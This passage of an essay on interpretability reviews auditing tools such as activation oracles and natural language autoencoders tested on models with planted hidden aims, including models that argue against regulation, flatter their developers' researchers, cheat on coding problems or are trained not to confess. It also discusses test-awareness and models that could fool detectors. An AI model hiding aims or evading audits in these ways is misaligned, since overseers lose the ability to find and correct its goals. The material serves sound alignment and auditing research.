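| Documents | No | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
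| Demonstrations | No | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Yes | Falls by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Yes | Falls by 3.8 points |

These gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor result, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The other four tools raised the success rate by about three points on average, compared with 16 to 23 points for the best questioning tools.

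Looking inside the model did help with some behaviours. One model argues against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but it succeeded in 15 with two of the questioning tools. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped with this behaviour, but having the model write user messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. It wrote messages in the voice of users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

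These results measure each tool together with the agent that uses it. In the model that cheats on programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming questions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have used the same evidence. Continuing raw text succeeds over 80% of the time on the document-trained models, probably because it resembles their training. On models that learned from demonstrations and were penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

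The scores also don't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent is allowed to name ten candidates. A tool could score well and still flag many harmless models, which would make it a poor filter for deciding what to release.

### Describing activations in words

A sparse autoencoder leaves someone to work out what a long list of features has in common. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained a language model to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations at those tokens:

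$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ comes from the model under study, and $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ so that the effect of $v_i$ is neither too weak nor too strong.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the assistant to talk like a pirate
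- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from

They then tested the oracles on secrets that appear in no prompt. Each Taboo model had been fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow a secret encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, however, a method that doesn't use the internals did better than the oracle. The best such method was to have the model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

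Wrong answers are common because nothing in this training teaches an oracle to answer "I don't know". In another experiment, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an oracle asked to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks gave a made-up theory about memorable brand names. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that an answer is more likely to be right if the oracle repeats it when asked again. In their Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Out of 100 cases, that gives about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and loses about 28 right answers that asking once would have given.

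Bauer and colleagues also created new training questions about what a model will write later in its reasoning, chosen so that the earlier text doesn't give the answer away. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. They still consider the gains in capability marginal and think the main improvement is that the oracles are easier to use.

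### Whose knowledge is it?

The training questions have answers that people can check in the text, so Christiano's problem of M* and BAD also applies to the describer. One describer might translate the activations accurately, while another might reconstruct the text that produced them and give the answer a reader would expect. Both would do equally well in training, but only the first would be useful when the model under study has learned something that the text doesn't reveal.

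*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) checked whether earlier tests could distinguish what a describer learns from the activations from what it could work out from the text. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had the text and the question but no activations got 64% right on average, the same as a trained describer that had the activations. With a Mistral model, the text-only version did better, at 68% against 61%. These tests therefore can't show that a describer learns anything from the activations beyond the text.

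Li and colleagues then taught models facts about people who don't exist, and asked a describer that had never seen these facts to find them in the models' activations:

| What the model under study had learned | Country right | Favourite food right |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the person's name | 72% | 19% |
| The same kinds of facts, shuffled between people | 3% | 3% |
| Invented names with invented facts | 0% | 0% |

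The describer did well only when a name made the answer easy to guess. Without the second row, the 72% would look like successful reading.

They also ran the test in reverse, with a describer that had learned the invented facts and a model under study that had not. An accurate description would contain none of the facts, yet the describer named the food from the invented facts 45% of the time. There were at most ten possible foods, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, and its 12% for countries may be luck alone. But the result for foods suggests that the describer was attributing facts it had learned itself to the other model.

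Activation oracles do somewhat better. On these shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open models got about 14% right and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%, compared with about 5% for an untrained open model. The oracles had not learned the facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations. In the formal framework of *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-only monitor only if the activations contain something that the input doesn't reveal. Secrets planted by fine-tuning meet this condition, which makes them useful tests.

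### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove the need for checkable answers. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of a few paragraphs, and a second model, $AR$, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

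Nobody has to know what the activation means. A plausible-sounding description is rewarded only if it helps the second model. Both models first train on summaries of texts, because otherwise the descriptions are gibberish. The trained pairs account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The two models could pass information through a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

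But a false statement can also help rebuild an activation. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) quote a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation correctly indicated that the text gives somebody's real name, but listed the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Even so, another language model could use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

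A correct claim about what the model expects next may have no support in the earlier text, so the first figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the claims misdescribe the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than details, and that claims which recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. They also found that the rate of false claims did not fall during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilt activations improved.

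The training can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and is correctly described as horizontal. The second model has to guess one direction. If it guesses left, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, guessing left would also give an average error of 2. Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the single guess with a model of all the activations that fit a description. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

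Planted secrets are a better test than such scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for the model with the Oxford secret, using only general text. Agents with this tool and chat access to the model found the hidden objective without any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions then mentioned known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't help.

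This is the best result so far for looking inside a model with a planted aim, but the researchers had advantages an ordinary auditor would lack. They chose the layer where earlier work on this model had found the relevant feature, and descriptions of a later layer never mentioned reward models as such. They had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The describer started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had learned about the Oxford paper too. As in Li and colleagues' reversed test, some of the mentions could come from the describer's own memory. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but those mentions would be weaker evidence of why the model added the chocolate.

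Describers can also compare two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between each Taboo model's activations and those of the model it came from, and recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. This requires a copy of the model from before it learned the secret, which its developer would normally have.

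### Networks with nothing to find

A method that finds something in every network should also be tested on a network with nothing to find, most clearly one with random weights, which has learned nothing. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), common automatic interpretability scores fail this test, probably because even a random network passes on information about its input. For example, a sparse autoencoder may find a feature that is active for legal terms. The label "legal terms" will fit it well, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares autoencoders with random baselines.

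A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found learned cognition, though the features in trained networks may still be meaningful. Researchers need a score that a random network can't get. Testing whether a method can recover a planted secret, such as the word "moon", provides one, because a random network doesn't contain that secret.

Complicated methods also need to beat simple ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on many classification tasks. In *AuditBench*, the autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. When Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently did no better than simple linear probes. But a probe doesn't help an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything, which is the situation sparse autoencoders and free descriptions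 are meant for.

### From planted behaviours to learned ones

Finding a planted behaviour shows only that a tool can find that kind of behaviour, planted in that way. *AuditBench* gives a reason not to generalise further, because its success rates depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over tools, audits found the same 14 behaviours 51.3% of the time when models had learned them from documents and were not penalised for confessing, but only 22.2% of the time when models had learned them from demonstrations and were penalised for confessing. Training that produces an unintended aim would differ from both of these methods.

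Planted aims may be unusually easy to identify. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas an aim that develops over a long training run may be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using models whose fine-tuning data were at least half ordinary conversation, though they still call their tests simplified and narrow. The model with the Oxford secret had also been given a written account of its aim. An English description of that aim can draw on the account, but there may be no such account of an unintended aim.

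When researchers don't already know what a model is hiding, they have to rely on indirect checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. Such signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. They also became more common when the researchers steered the model towards a representation of being tested, and less common when they steered it away. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The checks support the claim that the descriptions track something related to testing, but can't show that it is a belief about being tested.

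Even when nobody has planted a behaviour, researchers can sometimes check their explanation of it against the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then confirmed this independently by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This is a single case, though, and the fault was visible in the data once someone knew to look for it.

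## Using what a network has learned to build better systems

Readings can help developers find faults in training data, as with Opus 4.6. Many people who study learned cognition also expect that knowing how a network works will show them how to build a better one, as it did for ARC, on a tiny scale, with its hand-built AlgZoo networks. To support this for networks that people use, researchers have to show that a reading led to an improvement, not just report both in the same paper. The improvement should also be one that developers were unlikely to find by trial and error.

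### Blank tokens for images

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and turns each patch into a token. Developers often train such a network once and then use its activations for other tasks, such as outlining objects or estimating how far away they are. Meta's DINOv2 was very good for these tasks, but it did badly with LOST, a program that locates objects from a network's activations. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST.

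Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked for the reason in DINOv2's final activations. If we treat each token's activations as an arrow, about 2% of the arrows were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers formed around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They were mostly in plain background, on patches that looked like their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues then trained probes on single tokens:

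| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy on ordinary patches | Accuracy on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the image the patch was | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The outliers contained less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches as storage space and losing local detail as a result. They therefore retrained it with four extra tokens, called registers, which contain no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the registers took over their role.

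With registers added to DINOv2, LOST found an object in 55.4% of the images in one standard collection, up from 35.3%, though it still did better with DINO, at 61.9%. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for outlining objects from 46.6 to 47.9. The registers added less than 2% to the computation. They also removed the outliers from another network, OpenCLIP, but LOST then did slightly worse with it than before.

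Someone could have found registers by trial and error, and Darcet and colleagues credit a 2020 method, Memory Transformers, that had already added similar tokens to improve translation. But a developer who tried blank tokens on DINOv2 and checked only its ImageNet score might not have kept them for a gain of half a percentage point. Because Darcet and colleagues had examined what the network had learned, they had a reason to try the tokens and knew where to look for the benefit.

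A later method depends more on understanding what the network has learned. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activity to imitate registers, instead of retraining the network with extra tokens. Trying random combinations of neurons would have almost no chance of finding this edit. It is still unclear which networks need the fix, since Darcet and colleagues couldn't fully determine what makes outliers appear, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the question across architectures.

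### A gate on attention

Language models have a similar oddity. A transformer's attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into shares:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A head's attention shares always add up to 100%, even if no earlier token is relevant. With four tokens that all score 0, the head copies a quarter of its output from each. If the first token scores 5 instead, it gets 98%, and the head copies almost nothing from the others. Trained models often do something similar. In one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the first token got 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and a common explanation is that it absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

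Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that can turn a head's output down:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ contains the activations of the current token, and $W$ is a table of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates suppressed most of the output. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%.

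The gate also improved the model's performance. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate also raised the model's MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8 and increased its running time by less than 2%.

But the reading did not lead to this gate. Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants, which differed in where the gate was and how it worked, and analysed the attention sinks afterwards. So trial and error can find the gate, because that is how they found it. The analysis then helped them design variants to test why it works:

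| Variant | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| A gate for every entry of every head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| The same gate values for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| A gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| A gate that ignores the text | 36.4% | 5.917 |

The fourth row suggests that the attention sink was not the model's main limitation. With shared gate values, the model still had most of its sink, but its perplexity was nearly as good as with one value per head. Rescaling each head's output without a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues explain this by the two consecutive multiplications in an attention head, which amount to a single, rather limited one unless something non-linear comes between them.

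Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of two smaller models, one gated and one ordinary, from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, using a method that needs no further training. Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test with 128,000-token texts, and the ordinary one scored 31.7. They suspect that the sink adapts poorly to the change, but they don't have a rigorous explanation.

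A diagnosis may have led Bondarenko and colleagues to a similar gate earlier, in 2023. Qiu and colleagues mention this work, which used gates in smaller models to remove extreme activations. Its subtitle includes the phrase "helping attention heads do nothing", which suggests that the work started from the problem with the shares.

### Recall without attention

In the third case, the reading clearly came first. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, $x_i$, and updating it with each new input $u_i$:

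$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

$A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are tables of weights, and $y_i$ is the output. In 2022 these models used less compute than transformers on long texts but were worse at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated what state space models lacked compared with attention. Olsson and colleagues had studied the circuits that let transformers pick up patterns from a prompt, and argued that most of this ability comes from being able to do certain simple recall tasks. Fu and colleagues gave two such tasks to small state space models. In the first, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the second, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer 2. A two-layer attention model got 100% on both tasks. The better of two existing state space models got 35.6% on the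 first and 86.0% on the second.

The researchers concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens across the text. They designed a layer, H3, to do both:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three different weighted versions of the input, and each SSM is a state space model. For the pair "a 2", the layer can work like this:

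1. The shift model remembers the last few tokens, so it still contains "a" when the layer reads "2".
2. The inner multiplication lets the "2" through because an "a" came just before it.
3. The diagonal model stores the "2" for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" comes up again, the outer multiplication releases the stored "2".

H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. Fu and colleagues then trained several models of about 125 million parameters on web text. They also made versions in which two of the twelve layers used ordinary attention:

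| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier state space model | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | |

H3 alone closed most of the gap between the earlier model and the transformer. When both H3 and the earlier model had two attention layers, H3 was only 0.2 better. A developer who knew nothing about recall circuits could have beaten the transformer too, by trying two attention layers in the earlier model.

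H3 is still the best of the three cases for the claim that understanding helps design, because the researchers knew what they were trying to build and why. That understanding also reduced the compute needed for trial and error, since they could test a new layer on sequences of 20 or 30 tokens before training a model on 50 billion. But according to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, a more flexible method replaced H3's fixed construction about a year later by letting the input control how the summary changes.

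### Lessons from AlphaZero

People can also use what a network has learned to improve their own skills, rather than the next network. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, so its network may contain ideas that no human player has had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although the network was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans don't have, so they could not train a probe on labelled examples.

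They started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these probably required something it had learned late in training. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that the search had considered. A concept, for their purposes, is a direction $v$ in the network's activations that is more strongly present along the better line:

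$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after move $t$ of the better and the worse line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, favours directions that involve few neurons. Some further condition must exclude $v = 0$. For concepts about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

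This produces many directions, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First they checked whether another network could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in under 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the directions. The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, which activations from human games could describe about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games. Out of a thousand directions, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

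Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
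| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to the natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight's square further up the board, provoking a small pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead.

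Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, with only four players, this is a proof of concept, and that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A control group would have helped. The student network was compared with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to difficult positions chosen without looking inside the network. Players had been learning from AlphaZero's games for years, so such lessons might have worked just as well. We therefore don't know how much it helped to choose the puzzles using the network's internals.

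The reading also did not produce an explanation. Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples, as chess players usually do.

### Using a model as a microscope

Olah had proposed using AI in general this way in 2019. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that this was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Developers would train a capable model, examine what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions instead of deploying the model itself. Nick Cammarata named the idea microscope AI.

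For Flint's astronomers, this would mean extracting the law of gravity from their planet predictor and then doing the calculations themselves. They wouldn't have to trust the network's reports, which avoids Christiano's problem of training a model to report honestly. One reader of Hubinger's post thought the main safety benefit was that such a model doesn't need to predict how its outputs will affect what people do, so it wouldn't learn to manipulate them.

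Lemos and colleagues extracted Newton's law from a network designed to represent a force, but Vafa and colleagues' transformer apparently contained no single law to extract. Olah expected a full translation of a large network to be huge, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel's source code, but still understandable to people.

Even if microscope AI works well, it might lose out to models that act. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger discusses whether proposals like this one can compete with ordinary AI on training cost and performance. Performance looks like the bigger problem for microscope AI. After their lessons, some of the world's best chess players still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles, while anyone who could run AlphaZero would have had all of its moves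 immediately. Microscope AI is more promising where a single piece of knowledge is valuable by itself, such as the cause of a disease, than where a task requires thousands of quick decisions.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human understanding, and by a large margin. This "bitter lesson" casts doubt on all these efforts. In chess, for example, the early engines relied on human knowledge of the game, but AlphaZero surpassed people without any.

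Sutton's lesson, however, concerns knowledge of the task, and a register contains no knowledge about images, just as a gate contains none about language. Both remove an obstacle inside the network, and training determines how the new parts are used. The gate even helps developers apply more computation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 48-layer model on a trillion tokens with large update steps, training failed without the gate. With the gate, the same steps produced a better model than smaller ones. H3 fits Sutton's pattern better, because Fu and colleagues built it around two particular skills and a more general method soon replaced it.

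In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire makes a similar reply in defense of its plan to guide training with interpretability tools. It argues that this adds computation to training and doesn't write human rules into the model. Goodfire is a company that develops such tools, so it has a stake in the answer.

It is less clear whether improvements like the gate will still matter as training grows. In a 28-layer model, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens of training but by only 0.050 after 3.5 trillion. The two runs also used different batch sizes and update steps, so longer training may not explain the whole difference. The gains in the 48-layer model were larger. Qiu and colleagues' search through 30 variants is probably better evidence for Sutton's argument. They had enough compute to train that many models, so they didn't need to know about the attention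 sink in advance.

### Whether capability comes first

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, predicts that research into learned cognition will succeed, and will make AI more capable before it makes AI safer. He expects that if we could see in detail how a language model computes its outputs, we would find a mess of coincidences and hacks, which are presumably inefficient and sometimes interfere with one another. Untangling them is necessary for giving the model the right aims, but it also makes the model faster and more accurate. Soares thinks it is easier to notice that an architecture is wasteful than to work out how to direct it, so alignment research would always lag behind.

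All three architecture changes fit his prediction, because they improved performance and did nothing for alignment. But the researchers were trying to improve performance, so these results are weak evidence about which benefit usually comes first. Other readings have already been useful for safety, including the one that showed Sonnet 4.5 recognising the blackmail test. Registers improved DINOv2 and also made it easier to read, because its attention maps became cleaner.

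How much we should worry also depends on how much the readings contributed. If developers would have found the gate anyway, interpretability researchers did little to speed up AI by explaining it. But the less a reading adds to capability, the weaker the case for hoping that understanding will lead to better design.

A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether it is possible to put alignment first. According to the commenter, the Wright brothers, who are sometimes said to have solved steering before adding an engine, mostly worked on making better gliders. They collected their own data when the published figures turned out to be wrong, and solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to work on. Perhaps researchers likewise need capable models before they can learn to control them.

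Soares argues that if an AI system could take over, its developers' theory of how it thinks will have to be right the first time. In his view, the system will be in a situation unlike any they have tested, and they won't be able to fail and try again the way the Wright brothers could after a bad landing.

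## Searching for models with a desired internal property

Ordinary training selects networks by their outputs, so it can't distinguish a model that pursues what its developers intended from one that only behaves well during training. If developers could tell the two apart by reading a model's internals, they could reject bad models after training or shape a model while it is still learning. They could also limit training to networks that people can read, or find a model's goal and change it directly.

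### Rejecting finished models

The least invasive option is to use Filan's filter repeatedly. Developers train a model and inspect it, and if it fails the inspection, they throw it away and train another. How well this works depends on how often their training process produces good models.

Suppose that 20% of the models are bad, and that a detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Only 2.7% of the models that pass are bad. Now suppose that 99% of the models are bad. Even if the detector misses only 1% of them, about 52% of the models that pass are bad:

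| Out of 10,000 models | 20% bad, detector misses 10% of them | 99% bad, detector misses 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| Bad models that pass | 200 | 99 |
| Good models that pass | 7,200 | 90 |
| Share of passing models that are bad | 2.7% | 52% |
| Models trained for each good one that passes | 1.4 | 111 |

The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}$$

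In the first case, the odds of bad to good start at 1 to 4, and passing the detector divides them by 9. In the second, they start at 99 to 1, and passing divides them by 90. To bring the share of bad models among those that pass back to 2.7%, the detector could miss only about one bad model in 4,000. Measuring such a low miss rate would take thousands of models with a known fault, and AuditBench has 56.

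A second detector helps if it fails on different models than the first. With two independent detectors as good as the one in the second case, only 1.2% of the models that pass both would be bad. However, the developers would have to train about 120 models to get one that passes both.

Few developers could afford to discard that many models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* considers training runs that cost $10 billion each, and predicts that an organisation would discard several models at most before giving up on the approach. The post also notes that successive models aren't independent, because they come from the same people, data and ideas, so each failure is evidence that the whole approach rarely works.

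Developers should trust a model less if they had to discard several others to get it. Suppose they think it equally likely that their recipe produces 20% bad models or 99%, and they use the detector that misses 10% of bad models. If their first model passes, it has a 14% chance of being bad. If the detector flags the first three models and passes the fourth, the fourth has a 79% chance of being bad, because the three flagged models make the 99% rate much more likely.

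The post recommends using a good detector on cheap throwaway runs to learn which recipes produce good models, and then dropping the other recipes. This would improve the base rate, which caused the problem in the second case. Developers would also be selecting recipes by the detector's readings, so they could end up with one that merely fools it. But they would be choosing among perhaps a few dozen recipes, so they are less likely to fool the detector by accident than gradient descent, which can adjust billions of weights.

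### Training networks that people can read

The large number of near-optimal predictors, which D'Amour and colleagues treated as a danger, may also be an opportunity. If many networks do a task about equally well, some may be much easier to understand than others, and a training recipe could aim for those. Such networks may not exist for every task. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and clowns suggests that no network for recognising objects will be simple as a whole, though it could still have simple parts.

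In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with small language models for Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

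To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still reaching a target loss, by freezing the removed parts at their average activity. The circuits that remained in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on Python code. When they removed only the circuit, the sparse model did badly on the task.

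The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and understanding how it works made it possible to predict some of the model's mistakes. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested. But two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in ten, so the model should mistake long nested lists for short flat ones. It did get long nested lists wrong, and an unmatched bracket in a comment made it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also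 failed on long lists. They may use a similar method, although the shared mistake doesn't prove it.

These are among the clearest circuits found so far in a language model, but the researchers chose the three they studied by hand because those looked simple. Each took about a day of work, and the account of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

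According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse, readable one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better software could remove some of this waste, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability. Going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability remains a challenge.

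They also tried a use of sparse models that takes less compute. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. They suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception. The results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks.

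This comes closer than ordinary training to what Flint wanted from design, since the parts are simpler from the start. But the restriction favours small circuits regardless of what they do. A sparse model could have a readable circuit for deceiving people, so developers would still need to look for one.

### Rewarding a reading

Developers could also use a reading of a model's internals to decide which changes training makes. Hubinger proposed a version of this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* to address the risk that a model does well in training but behaves terribly on some later input. Following Christiano, he wanted a standard of acceptable behaviour such that a model would be safe if it always met the standard and also got a high reward on average. Since testers may never find the bad input, an overseer would judge the model using tools that examine its internals,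 and training would use that judgement as well as the model's outputs.

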